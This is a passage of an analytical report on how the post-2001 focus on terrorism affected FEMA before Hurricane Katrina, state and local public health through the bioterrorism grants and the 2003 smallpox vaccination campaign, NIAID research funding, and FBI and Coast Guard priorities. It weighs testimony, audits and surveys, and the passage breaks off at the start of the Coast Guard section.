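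The turn to terrorism was only one reason FEMA lost staff. Many long-serving employees were reaching retirement age, and FEMA had reorganised itself more than five times in ten years, delaying hiring each time. Morale was also very low. In 2003 FEMA came last in a ranking of federal workplaces based on staff surveys.

The decline of FEMA's national emergency response teams probably mattered more once the storm arrived. These teams travel to a disaster, set up a joint command with state officials and direct federal operations. Bill Carwile, who coordinated the federal response in Mississippi, testified that FEMA once had a team of about 125 hand-picked people who held regular exercises together and had their own satellite equipment. After 2002 the teams lost their funding and equipment and stopped holding exercises. In June 2004 FEMA's senior field coordinators warned Brown in a memo that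 the teams were unprepared, and the House committee found no sign that anyone acted on the warning.

Carwile's testimony is the best evidence that FEMA became worse at responding to disasters, because he compares the same kind of team before and after. He does not show that the team's funding went to counterterrorism instead. The earlier team had deployed to the Winter Olympics in February 2002, so some of its funding may have ended with the Games.

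### Warnings before the storm

People outside DHS had been warning that the merger could weaken FEMA since before it took place. In a July 2002 study quoted by Weitz, the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, expected a merged FEMA to become less effective in natural disasters as time and attention went to other tasks. In December 2002 FEMA's acting inspector general, Richard Skinner, reported similar worries in Congress and among the public. Skinner later signed the 2006 review of FEMA's performance in Katrina.

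Witt told Congress in March 2004 that FEMA could not have been as responsive in his time if there had been "layers of federal bureaucracy" between him and the White House. In testimony to a House committee, the sociologist Kathleen Tierney (2007), who directed the Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado, recalled his warning and her own. In papers from 2003 and 2004, she had argued that new terrorism programmes were eclipsing other hazards and sidelining professional emergency managers. She used the term "9-12 syndrome" for the underlying belief that the attacks had made everything learned before them obsolete. Less than a year before Katrina, her centre's newsletter published the sociologist Shirley Laska's scenario of a major hurricane striking New Orleans.

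The most specific warning came from the National Emergency Management Association, which represents state emergency managers. Its president, Dave Liebersbach, told a House subcommittee in April 2005 that if the September 2004 hurricanes came again in five years, "we will fail the way we are going". In July he wrote to members of Congress that DHS had a "total lack of focus on natural-hazards preparedness". According to the History News Network excerpt, he and colleagues told Chertoff in person about two weeks before Katrina that the department was weakening emergency management.

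According to additional views printed with the Senate's *Hurricane Katrina*, Brown said he had also told the White House chief of staff and other senior officials several times that FEMA was not getting the money or people it needed.

These warnings were all made before Katrina, and most came from people who knew the system well. Those people also had interests to protect. State managers stood to lose influence over grants, Witt was defending his own reforms, and Brown was fighting for his agency. Liebersbach's warning also suggests that FEMA still worked fairly well in 2004, a year and a half after it joined DHS. He credited that year's response to older programmes whose benefits had not yet worn off.

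### The argument that terrorism caused the failure

Tierney gave a fuller explanation in *The Red Pill*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council published shortly after the storm. She argued that security agencies and their contractors had designed the new system with almost no advice from emergency managers or social scientists who study disasters. In *Using Organizations* (2005), the organisational sociologist Charles Perrow argued that political leaders had used FEMA for purposes other than disaster relief, including counterterrorism, rewarding supporters and giving contracts to private companies. Thomas Birkland put more weight on doctrine in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009). He thought federal officials had imposed top-down command on work that local responders must often improvise.

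The three accounts share an argument with three premises:

1. After September 2001, federal leaders moved money, authority and attention from natural hazards to terrorism.
2. This made FEMA less able to respond to a very large natural disaster.
3. A more capable FEMA would have responded to Katrina substantially better.

If all three are true, the turn to terrorism caused a substantial part of the failure. Birkland adds that FEMA's decline can be shown without Katrina, so his view of the agency could be right even if no agency could have coped with the storm.

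The evidence that authority and attention shifted toward terrorism is strong, because ODP took over FEMA's grants and most of DHS's planning scenarios were attacks. The evidence that money shifted is weaker, since most of what FEMA lost from its operating budget went to overheads and audits. Weitz also argues that spending totals cannot show neglect of natural disasters, because spending on terrorism can also help prepare for them. That is a fair objection to adding up grants, but it does not rebut Carwile's account of a particular team that FEMA stopped training.

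### What had declined before September 2001

Some of FEMA's weaknesses predated the September 11 attacks. Birkland himself dates the start of the decline to earlier in 2001, when the new Bush administration ended Project Impact. Witt had created this programme, through which FEMA helped local governments and businesses work together to reduce damage from future disasters. The administration announced its end on the day of the Nisqually earthquake near Seattle. According to Perrow, strengthening work funded by FEMA protected homes and schools in that earthquake. Brown, then FEMA's general counsel, told a conference that year that the administration saw little value in the programme. Birkland concedes that hardly anyone had evaluated it, so its supporters had little data to counter Brown's claim.

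Joe Allbaugh, who became FEMA's director in 2001 after managing Bush's election campaign, also wanted the federal government to do less. He told Congress that disaster aid might have become an "oversized entitlement program" and that states and local governments should take back the leading role. The September attacks cannot explain these choices. Ending Project Impact also does little to explain the slow response to Katrina, because strengthening buildings would not have helped deliver water to stranded people.

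In her SSRC essay, Tierney called the Witt years "an anomaly" and wrote that FEMA returned to "business as usual" under Allbaugh. If she is right, FEMA might have deteriorated even without the turn to terrorism, which weakens her case that the policies adopted after the attacks were to blame.

Exercises had been declining for even longer. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that FEMA stopped holding large-scale exercises in 1998, under Witt, after staff questioned whether they were worth the expense. The exercise budget fell by more than 90 per cent in ten years, to less than $200,000, while a single large exercise costs at least $500,000. Only one employee in the exercise section still planned exercises.

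The reviewers also found that before 2001 FEMA had done no planning specifically for catastrophic natural disasters, apart from hurricane evacuation plans. In 2001 FEMA listed a major hurricane striking New Orleans among the three most likely catastrophes in the country, and its director asked for a planning project. This led to Hurricane Pam, a July 2004 exercise in which more than 350 people planned for a slow-moving storm that flooded the city. The plan was still a draft when Katrina arrived, but FEMA had no such plan in the 1990s.

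Lack of money held this work back. FEMA asked DHS for an extra $4.5 million in fiscal 2005 to plan for catastrophes in five high-risk places, but did not get it. It paid for Pam by cutting other programmes, and its leaders never funded a second round of sessions, due in April 2005, on transport, communications and security. According to the Senate chapter on FEMA, DHS also refused $100 million for catastrophic planning in fiscal 2004 and $80 million for response teams in fiscal 2005.

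Displacement may have done the most harm through these refusals, which came while DHS was giving out more than $2 billion a year in terrorism grants. However, Congress had voted that money for terrorism, so DHS could not simply have spent it on Pam. It is also unclear whether an administration trying to shrink the federal role in disasters would have approved the requests if the attacks had not happened.

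The reorganisation also harmed FEMA without moving any money. The inspector general concluded that FEMA's adjustment to the National Response Plan significantly impeded its early response. Chertoff did not put the plan into effect until 30 August, more than a day after landfall, although Weitz leaves open whether acting earlier would have helped. Any large reorganisation would have caused some of this confusion, but this one happened because of the attacks, so the delay counts as an effect of the turn to terrorism even though it was not displacement.

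### Could a stronger FEMA have coped?

The best-supported rival explanation is Katrina's scale. The storm devastated about 90,000 square miles, displaced more than 700,000 people and knocked out power, telephones and many radio systems. The House committee found that FEMA's response was in some respects greater than ever before, and that the same federal capability would have succeeded in a less catastrophic storm. But it also concluded that FEMA's problems with staff, training and structure had made its poor performance in a disaster of this size "all but inevitable". These findings can both be true if FEMA had been weakened and the storm would have strained it anyway. Birkland accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the FEMA of the Clinton years, and Tierney told Congress that the first few days would have been almost insurmountable for any system.

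Perrow found this explanation persuasive but thought it did not fit the kind of mistakes officials made. Being overwhelmed may explain why an agency runs out of trucks, but not why it insists on paperwork. FEMA turned away volunteer doctors because they were not licensed in the state. It would not send help without the proper request forms, even where fax machines had stopped working. Evacuation flights waited while officials looked for air marshals and security screeners, a delay caused directly by rules introduced after the 2001 attacks.

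His own explanation was that experienced managers had left and morale had fallen, so the remaining staff were afraid to break rules. He cited a union survey of 84 FEMA employees in which 80 per cent called it a poorer agency. He admitted that he knew of no research confirming the link between morale and rule-following, and many of his examples come from early news reports. He also left open whether FEMA did better in Florida in 2004 because it was still sound, because the storms were easier, or because the White House cared more about a politically important state.

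Comparing Mississippi with Louisiana during Katrina gives some support to the idea that trained teams mattered. Carwile happened to have many members of the old national team with him in Mississippi, and he believed that trained teams would have made some difference. His counterpart in Louisiana, Scott Wells, said that the advance team had perhaps half the staff needed for a day shift. But Mississippi did not have to rescue people from a large flooded city, so much of the contrast may have had nothing to do with FEMA.

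State and local governments also differed in how well they were prepared. Tierney said that Louisiana and New Orleans lacked the capacity even to begin to cope, although the threat was well understood, and Birkland noted that Mayor Ray Nagin and his staff failed to carry out the city's existing emergency plan. The inspector general noted that Florida needed much less federal help after Hurricane Wilma in October 2005 than North Carolina had needed after Isabel in 2003, although Wilma was far stronger. State preparation evidently made a large difference. Federal grant rules had steered some local spending towards terrorism, so the weakness of New Orleans was partly connected to federal policy, but those rules did not stop the city from carrying out the plan it already had.

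FEMA's leadership is another explanation. Brown had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association and had little experience of emergencies before he joined FEMA. Patrick Rhode, his acting deputy, had worked on Bush's 2000 campaign. Eric Tolbert, who directed FEMA's response division until February 2005, told Senate investigators that political appointees in the senior ranks were "what killed us". Several managers just below them, however, had decades of experience in policing, firefighting or emergency management.

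Administrations had long appointed allies to FEMA, a practice that had little to do with terrorism and that the 1993 review after Hurricane Andrew had already criticised. Brown's case does not fit easily with a simple account in which terrorism displaced other hazards, because he defended the all-hazards approach inside DHS more persistently than anyone. Senate investigators found that he refused to work within the department's chain of command, which may have made it harder for him to win support there.

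### How much of the failure was displacement?

The turn to terrorism probably explains some of the delay and suffering after the flood, but only a small part of the death toll. If the same storm had struck in 2000, FEMA's director would have been an experienced emergency manager with direct access to the president, and its staff would have used a response plan they knew and worked more closely with the states. Help would probably have arrived faster. But FEMA would have had no plan for a flooded New Orleans and no recent practice in a large-scale exercise, and the levees would still have failed. Tierney attributes most of the deaths to those levee failures.

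Nobody can quantify how much the turn to terrorism contributed, even to the delay. Because of it, FEMA clearly lost its role in state preparedness and had to work with an unfamiliar plan. The vacancies, untrained teams and refused planning requests are much harder to attribute. They came when DHS was preoccupied with terrorism, but also when the administration wanted a smaller federal role in disasters and had put inexperienced people in charge of FEMA. Any of these could have led officials to refuse the requests, and the inquiries did not establish which did.

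## Did bioterrorism money strengthen or weaken ordinary public health and research?

Bioterrorism money improved many health departments and did not shrink the total budget for other infectious disease research, but it drew people away from ordinary public health and research work. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and exposed how weak many public health agencies were. In response, the federal government gave these agencies large new grants, while FEMA's operating budget was falling. In 2002 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offered $918 million to states, territories and a few large cities to prepare for bioterrorism, and another federal agency offered $125 million for hospitals.

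Some health officials were uneasy about bioterrorism funding from the start. *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner 2004), a history based largely on interviews with state officials, describes the president's budget proposal of early 2002, which would have cut CDC's chronic disease programme by $57 million and its infectious disease control by $10 million. Georges Benjamin, who then led the association of state health officials, warned against funding "one thing at the expense of another". But a proposed cut is weak evidence that bioterrorism money displaced other spending, because Congress can refuse it. Better evidence comes from a smallpox vaccination campaign in 2003 and a dispute over research grants in 2005.

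### The smallpox campaign

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but American officials feared that a hostile government or a terrorist group had kept some of the virus. On 13 December 2002 President Bush announced that vaccination would be mandatory for selected military personnel and voluntary for civilian health workers. He said the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

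CDC wanted to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox in 30 days, so they could trace cases, treat patients and vaccinate the public if an attack came. The states' plans added up to 439,584 people, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the final report of a committee that advised CDC on the campaign. A second stage was to reach up to 10 million other health workers, police officers and firefighters.

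At first the smallpox campaign had no money of its own. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) records that on 22 November 2002 CDC told the states to submit plans for it by 9 December and to pay for it by redirecting the bioterrorism grants they already had.

Smallpox vaccination began on 24 January 2003 with four doctors in Connecticut. By 4 April, health departments and hospitals had vaccinated 31,297 people, about 6 per cent of CDC's target. Hundreds of hospitals had declined to take part because they thought the vaccine, which can spread from a vaccinated nurse to a patient, was a greater risk than an attack. Many workers also worried that nobody would compensate them if it made them ill. In late March, three vaccinated people died of heart attacks. By the end of April, only a few hundred people a week were volunteering. Later research found no more heart attacks than would be expected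 without the vaccine, but linked it to inflammation of the heart. By July 2004, the total vaccinated had reached 39,579, or 9 per cent of the number in the states' plans.

CDC suggested in the spring of 2003 that 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough. GAO recommended that CDC work with the states to revise their targets, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### What the campaign cost

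Federal and local officials differed widely on the cost of smallpox vaccination. At a U.S. Senate hearing on 29 January 2003, CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, put it at $10 to $15 per injection. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), which represents nearly 3,000 local health agencies, had estimates from four large cities of $142 to $220 per person. Gerberding counted only the work of giving the vaccine in a clinic and assumed that the earlier grants had already paid for the staff and systems around it. NACCHO also counted planning, training, record-keeping and follow-up, which were considerable for a vaccine with unusually serious side effects. A practice clinic in Arlington, Virginia, needed 80 staff to handle 90 to 100 people an hour.

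NACCHO later estimated an average cost of $204 per person vaccinated, and the state health officials' association estimated $265. At those prices, the 439,584 vaccinations in the states' plans would have cost roughly $90 million to $116 million, or 10 to 13 per cent of the $918 million that CDC had offered in 2002. State and local officials said that by March 2003 they had committed all but about 7 per cent of their grants to other bioterrorism work. Most therefore could not carry out the campaign as planned without taking money or staff from something else.

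In May the federal health department offered another $100 million, about enough for the whole first stage. By then the campaign was nearly over. One local official told a House committee that the money came too late for her agency, which had already "cut other commitments".

### NACCHO's surveys

NACCHO ran a short web survey of local health agencies in the week before the Senate hearing, and 718 replied. Its executive director, Patrick Libbey, gave the results to the senators. Later reports of NACCHO's findings contain higher figures for the harm. GAO published two of these figures in April, and *Terror Fears Bring New Health Funding* (Scherr, 2003), a September news report, repeated one of them alongside the figure for benefits.

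| Effect on the agency | Senate testimony, January 2003 | Later reports, April to September 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox work hurt other bioterrorism preparedness | 58% | 79% |
| Other public health services suffered | 35% | 53% |
| Preparedness work helped other public health activities | 37% | 37% |

Both columns probably come from the same survey, so the later one probably doesn't show the damage getting worse. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003), an article in a health policy newsletter, explains that the 79 per cent refers to the 539 agencies that answered that question. This is about 426 agencies, or 59 per cent of 718. NACCHO's research brief, on which the article was based, also said that the disruption had occurred before anyone was vaccinated, which dates the answers to January.

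The gap between 35 and 53 per cent is harder to explain. The higher figure may also leave out agencies that skipped the question, since 35 per cent of 718 is about 251 agencies, which would be 53 per cent if about 474 had answered. But the wording differed too: 35 per cent of agencies said that smallpox work was harming their other programmes, while GAO reported that 53 per cent blamed smallpox and other bioterrorism efforts together.

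NACCHO's separate surveys of costs, which produced the $204 average, did not ask about these effects.

On either set of figures, the work that suffered most often was other preparation for terrorism, such as planning for anthrax, ricin or a radioactive bomb. An agency that had started to build a general capacity to deal with attacks was now working on one disease, smallpox, which no longer existed in nature. Ordinary health services suffered too. Libbey testified that 182 jurisdictions had postponed or cancelled clinics for services such as childhood and influenza vaccination, and that some staff had moved from tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases to working only on smallpox.

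The survey is good evidence that agencies commonly diverted staff time, but not of how much they diverted. Only about a quarter of local agencies replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. NACCHO was also asking Congress for money. The survey counts an agency that put off one clinic for a week the same as one that stopped tracing tuberculosis cases for a month. The 37 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation. Those agencies were describing the effects of preparedness work, and Libbey attributed the benefit to new relationships with hospitals, doctors and emergency services, so an agency could truthfully report both that benefit and a cancelled clinic.

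### What local health departments lost and gained

Outside researchers found milder effects. Staiti, Katz and Hoadley (2003), in *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?*, reported on visits to 12 communities chosen to represent the country. They found that preparing for bioterrorism had given public health more visibility, stronger infrastructure and better communication with other services. It had also diverted staff and delayed some programmes, but these harms were modest. The researchers had less reason than NACCHO to stress the damage, but they also began their visits in autumn 2002, before the smallpox campaign. As the visits continued into 2003, they heard growing concern that the campaign was taking resources from routine immunisation, health promotion and screening. The study is therefore compatible with the survey if the grants, unlike the smallpox campaign, were mostly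 helpful.

Local experience varied. According to CBS News' *Smallpox Planning Vs. Polio Shots?*, Memphis put some childhood immunisations and diabetes screenings on hold, and Camden County, New Jersey, cancelled family planning clinics, while a spokesman for Maryland's health department saw no discernible effect on daily work. Bob Keller, who ran the health department in McLean County, Illinois, told Scherr that terrorism work took about 40 hours of staff time a month away from tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases. That is only about a quarter of one full-time job. Onondaga County, New York, received $458,000 for bioterrorism and spent $485,635 more than that. Its health commissioner said the county had shortchanged work on tuberculosis and cancer, and home visits to women with high-risk pregnancies.

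In the most alarming case, Seattle was fighting its worst tuberculosis outbreak in 30 years when its health director, Alonzo Plough, said that nurses who might have been out looking for infected people were at smallpox planning meetings instead. He also blamed a shrinking budget. One homeless man with tuberculosis went undiagnosed until he came to an emergency room in February 2003. But the smallpox campaign is unlikely to explain much of the slow start to the response, because the outbreak began in 2002 and CDC asked for smallpox plans only in late November of that year.

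Many states were in the same position. A recession had cut their tax revenue, and they reduced health spending just as the bioterrorism grants arrived. Ohio cut its health department's budget by more than a fifth, which reduced maternal and child health clinics and immunisation. Those losses would have happened without the bioterrorism programme, but the contrast with the new federal money made it look as if bioterrorism work had displaced ordinary public health. States could not use the grants to fill the gaps, because they had to spend the money on bioterrorism. Legislators in Texas were considering a 12 per cent cut that threatened the state's hepatitis work and cancer registry, while its federally funded bioterrorism work was safe.

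In Kentucky, the effects of job losses are hard to separate from those of the shift to bioterrorism. The health department there lost 40 of its 400 positions and moved maternal and child health doctors to bioterrorism. Its commissioner, Rice Leach, told Markowitz and Rosner that the move caused no net loss of staff in the department but left maternal and child health a person short. The move clearly diverted staff, but the federal money may also have kept those doctors employed. If the state would otherwise have laid them off, maternal and child health would have lost them anyway.

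Other departments used the grants to rebuild. Texas hired 32 people for its eight regional health offices, and local departments there hired two to three times as many. Dennis Perrotta, the state epidemiologist, said these teams also worked on other infectious diseases and that he had "only dreamed about" such capacity when he took the job. But bioterrorism grants and smallpox took up 90 per cent of his own time. Poki Namkung, the health director in Berkeley, California, said the city had not cut anything and was using the money to improve communication with hospitals and clinics. One of the city's volunteer health commissioners disagreed, saying staff time had been diverted from poor minority neighbourhoods.

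An outbreak of monkeypox in May and June 2003 partially tested the smallpox preparations. The disease, which resembles smallpox, had spread from imported African rodents to pet prairie dogs and then to people, with 71 confirmed or suspected cases in six states. The Institute of Medicine concluded from officials' accounts that the smallpox campaign had helped. Doctors had recently learned to recognise this family of diseases, and trained vaccinators were available to give smallpox vaccine to 30 people who had been or might be exposed. But CDC did not learn of the outbreak for 13 days, a delay that could have been disastrous with smallpox. A working group of public health experts convened by the Century Foundation, a policy research organisation, also took a mixed view of the grants as a whole. It found considerable improvements in public health but substantial remaining vulnerabilities, according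 to Infection Control Today's *Are Bioterrorism Dollars Making Us Safer*.

Hillel Cohen, an epidemiologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, objected that such benefits required large sacrifices. He pointed out that influenza killed some 20,000 Americans a year and called dual use "the least efficient use of resources". He was right that a dollar meant for influenza would normally do more against influenza than a dollar meant for smallpox, but this matters only if Congress would have voted the money for influenza. Namkung said that the bioterrorism grants were the first significant money her department had received to rebuild. Cohen's objection is much stronger against the smallpox campaign, which used money and staff that health departments already had.

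### The microbiologists' open letter

In research, the dispute was over grants from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, in which 758 microbiologists argued that NIH had diverted money from research important to public health towards diseases that mattered mainly as weapons. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor who helped organise the letter, said in *Scientists*, Miller's news report on the dispute, that critical basic research was going undone.

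The microbiologists compared the grants NIAID awarded in fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with those it awarded from fiscal 2001 to January 2005:

| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | fifteenfold |
| Model microorganisms not related to biodefence | 490 | 289 | −41% |
| Disease-causing microorganisms not related to biodefence | 627 | 457 | −27% |

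Model microorganisms are species that biologists study because they are easy to work with and because biologists can use what they learn to understand other species. Losing that research would eventually harm biodefence too, since scientists who understand how bacteria work in general are better able to develop drugs against anthrax.

NIAID published its full reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding*, on 17 March 2005. It denied that biodefence had taken anything from other research and gave its budget as evidence. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and exclude NIAID's contributions to the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria abroad.

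| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence | Other NIAID research | Biodefence share | Growth in other NIAID research | Growth in all NIH research outside biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 2% | – | – |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2% | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 8% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 32% | 13.6% | 9.7% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 39% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 39% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
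| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 | 38% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Between 2001 and 2005, NIAID's biodefence funding grew almost fortyfold. Funding for its other research fell sharply as a share of the budget but still grew by 32 per cent, or $647 million, before adjusting for inflation.

NIAID also argued that the new money would never have gone to its other research, because the administration had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion on biodefence research and could have given it to the Defense Department or DHS. NIAID had an interest in this account, but NIH's budget is consistent with it. From 2001 to 2005, NIAID's non-biodefence research grew slightly more than non-biodefence research in the rest of NIH, which grew by about 30 per cent. If biodefence had been taking money from NIAID's other research, that research should have grown more slowly than research at institutes with little biodefence.

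The comparison would miss a loss that all the institutes shared. Growth in NIH's non-biodefence budget fell from 9.7 per cent in 2003 to 1.8 per cent in 2005. Legislators who had just voted more than a billion dollars for biodefence may have felt less need to be generous with the rest. But Congress had just finished doubling NIH's budget, which alone could explain the slowdown.

### How both sides could be right

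The microbiologists and NIAID were measuring different things. The microbiologists' letter concerned basic research on bacteria and other microorganisms, while NIAID's "other research" also covers subjects such as AIDS and immunology, so the microbiologists' field could shrink even as the broader category grew. The letter also counted grants, while NIAID mainly cited spending. Because grants were becoming more expensive, their number could fall even as spending rose.

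NIAID reported that it supported 3,242 non-biodefence research project grants in 2001, 3,478 in 2003 and an estimated 3,280 in 2005. Over those four years, the money for these grants rose by 23 per cent but their number by only 1 per cent, because the average annual cost of a grant rose from about $408,000 to $495,000. NIAID blamed the fall after 2003 on inflation and a flattening budget, and denied that it had cut anything. The cause would have made little difference to a microbiologist applying for a grant. Meanwhile, the number of biodefence grants rose from 95 to 887.

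These totals may also understate how quickly conditions changed for new applicants. NIAID supported 3,376 non-biodefence grants in 2004 but reported only 845 successful applications for them that year, so most of the grants must have continued from earlier years. A sharp fall in new awards would take several years to show fully in the totals.

NIAID raised three objections to the letter's method. The simplest was that the two periods differed in length, the earlier one lasting five years and the later one four years and four months. This is a real mistake, but it can be corrected by comparing grants per year, although NIAID claimed it made comparison impossible. If awards came evenly through the year, the annual number of grants still fell substantially, by about 32 per cent for model microorganisms (instead of 41) and about 16 per cent for other disease-causing microorganisms (instead of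 27).

The letter also relied on a search of CRISP, a public database of research projects, for the names of organisms. NIAID objected that a name in a project's summary does not prove the project studies that organism, and said that more summaries mention plague than NIAID has grants to study it. Counting projects this way probably exaggerates the rise from 33 to 497, because after 2001 scientists had good reason to mention a bioweapons agent wherever they could. It might also explain some of the fall in other grants, if mentioning plague was enough to move a project into the biodefence group. NIAID did not show how many projects the letter had misclassified.

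The most damaging objection was that the letter's count covered only grants reviewed by four panels of scientists, although 21 panels reviewed the bacterial physiology grants that NIAID awarded in 2000, and 30 did so in 2004. If applications moved from those four panels to others, the move would have appeared in the count as a loss. NIAID added that when it counted all the panels, awards in bacterial physiology rose significantly once the biodefence money arrived in 2003.

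But that total included bacterial research funded by biodefence money, so it cannot show whether other bacterial research grew or shrank. Showing that would require the yearly number of non-biodefence bacteriology awards from all the panels, which NIAID did not give in its reply. The letter's 41 per cent is therefore unreliable, but NIAID did not refute the claim that basic work on harmless or low-priority bacteria had declined.

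### Biodefence research on ordinary diseases

Biodefence also overlapped with other research more than the budget suggests. NIAID's list of biodefence organisms had more than 50 entries, including influenza, salmonella and drug-resistant tuberculosis, all of which cause illness without a deliberate attack. Three diseases that the letter listed as important to public health (tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis) received some biodefence money. Some of the $1,658 million for 2005 therefore paid for the kind of research the microbiologists wanted.

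NIAID reported that the research it funded at universities and other outside institutions grew sharply between 2000 and 2004, by 105 per cent for tuberculosis, 270 per cent for salmonella and 560 per cent for shigella. It did not give the amounts in dollars, and a small programme can grow sixfold without costing much. NIAID's total non-biodefence budget grew by 46 per cent in the same years. Malaria research grew by 40 per cent and basic research on the bacteria behind sepsis and hospital infections by 49 per cent, roughly in line with that total. The diseases whose funding grew much faster were often on the biodefence list, which suggests that the extra money helped ordinary diseases mainly when officials could also classify them as possible weapons.

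Biodefence also attracted scientists. Applicants for biodefence grants were only slightly more likely to succeed in 2004 than other applicants (25.9 per cent against 23.5 per cent), but NIAID also ran special competitions with money reserved for biodefence. When asked whether researchers were leaving other fields, NIAID did not deny it, but said they were still adding to general knowledge of infectious disease. It added that influenza specialists had moved to SARS, a new respiratory disease, when it appeared in 2003, without weakening influenza research. This argument is reasonable for a scientist who takes methods from one bacterium to another, but less reassuring when specialists leave a field for years, because fewer experienced people may apply for the field's money even if its budget stays the same.

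## Why did the same shock change some agencies more than others?

The attacks of September 2001 changed the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Coast Guard, FEMA and the health departments by very different amounts. By 2004 the FBI had a third fewer agents working on ordinary crime than in 2000. The Coast Guard increased its port security patrols thirteenfold, yet its hours on everything else fell by only 5 or 6 per cent. FEMA lost money and staff but never became a counterterrorism agency. These differences seem to depend mainly on whether an agency's existing staff could do counterterrorism work and on how much extra capacity it received, and less on legal protection or a good reputation.

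### Attention at the top

*Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) argued that an agency's response to a new priority depends on how it organises attention, because no organisation can consider everything at once. If specialised divisions each watch their own subject, the agency can follow many at the same time, but its leaders may find it hard to redirect. If the leaders make more of the decisions themselves, they can change direction quickly, but only on the few subjects they have time for.

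May and colleagues illustrated the theory by tracing federal agencies' attention to terrorism as it rose on the national agenda in the 1980s and 1990s, and then after 2001. President Bush first set up a White House office to focus the agencies on terrorism and then created DHS, which *The Paradox of Agency Issue Attention* (May and Workman, 2009) describes as the largest federal reorganisation since 1946. DHS centralised attention to terrorism, and the 2008 article identifies a paradox in the result. Leaders' limited attention greatly restricts the control that concentrating authority at the top seems to give them over what policy an organisation makes and how fast.

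The FBI, the Coast Guard and FEMA differed in skills, budgets and legal duties as well as in how they organised attention. Comparing them can illustrate how attention might affect change, but it is weaker evidence than a test.

### The FBI's agents

In May 2002 the FBI's director issued a list of ten priorities, with terrorism first and foreign espionage second, and moved more than 500 field agents from ordinary crime to terrorism. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General audited the effects twice. *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004) compared the FBI's work in fiscal 2000 and 2003. For *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), the office added 2004 and asked other law enforcement agencies how the change had affected them.

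The auditors compared the FBI's timekeeping records with the positions it assigned to each kind of crime. In those records, three agents who each spend a third of their time on a kidnapping count as one agent.

| Field agents on traditional crime | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions for drugs and organised crime | 2,279 | 1,547 | −32% |
| Positions for violent crime | 2,004 | 1,711 | −15% |
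| Positions for white-collar crime | 2,460 | 2,342 | −5% |
| Positions for civil rights | 153 | 153 | 0% |
| All positions | 6,896 | 5,753 | −17% |
| Agents actually working on these crimes | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |

The number of FBI agents working on ordinary crime fell by 2,190 over the four years, nearly twice the planned reduction of 1,143 positions. Even the planned figure overstates what FBI leaders decided in response to the attacks, because 440 of those positions had gone by fiscal 2001. Most of that earlier drop occurred because the White House budget office had ordered the FBI, before the attacks, to stop reporting positions it could not afford to fill. The leaders therefore moved a net of about 700 positions out of ordinary crime after 2001.

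Much of the gap came from an instruction that field offices must address every terrorism matter. Managers kept their counterterrorism squads fully staffed, so every vacancy was on a criminal squad. When a counterterrorism agent left on a temporary assignment, a criminal agent usually filled in. Counterterrorism squads also had priority for the surveillance teams, so criminal investigators had to do their own surveillance, which was time-consuming. Prosecutors and other officials told the auditors that the more experienced agents tended to work on terrorism, and FBI managers generally agreed.

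This fits the paradox that May and colleagues describe. The FBI's leaders could set the direction of the change but did not control its size, because their instruction had no upper limit and dozens of field offices applied it separately. A high place on the director's list did not guarantee that a program would keep its agents. Public corruption ranked above every other traditional crime and still lost agents between 2000 and 2004, though the FBI produced evidence of a recovery in 2005. Corporate fraud, the top priority among financial crimes, gained agents.

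The FBI opened 45 per cent fewer criminal cases in 2004 than in 2000, but the number of non-terrorism matters it referred to federal prosecutors fell by only 27 per cent. It had told its offices to concentrate on the most significant cases, so many of the cases it no longer opened were probably minor. The number of agents working on bank frauds of less than $100,000, for example, fell from 111 to 20, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that no other agency had substantially filled the gap.

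The Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms bureau partly made up for the FBI's withdrawal from drug cases. The FBI referred 1,593 fewer drug matters to prosecutors in 2004 than in 2000, while the other two agencies together referred 558 more, about a third of the FBI's decrease. Drug referrals from all agencies combined fell by 10 per cent, partly because the immigration and customs agency also referred fewer.

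How much the public lost is less clear. Of the 1,265 state and local agencies that answered the auditors' survey, only 5 to 9 per cent said the FBI's shift had impaired their work on any one broad type of crime. Police were more critical in interviews, but the auditors had chosen some departments because they reported an effect. AviationPros' *FBI's Focus on Fighting Terrorism*, a news report on a newspaper's six-month investigation, gives a more alarming estimate that about 2,000 more white-collar criminals would have been in prison if the FBI had kept investigating financial crime at its earlier rate. That is only right if the cases the FBI dropped were as strong as those it had been bringing, which is doubtful if it dropped the weakest first.

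### The Coast Guard's hours

The Coast Guard rescues sailors, polices fishing, maintains buoys, breaks ice and intercepts drug smugglers, and its boats can also guard a harbour. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) counted the hours Coast Guard ships, boats and aircraft spent on each programme. The "before" column below is a yearly average for the two years to June 2001.

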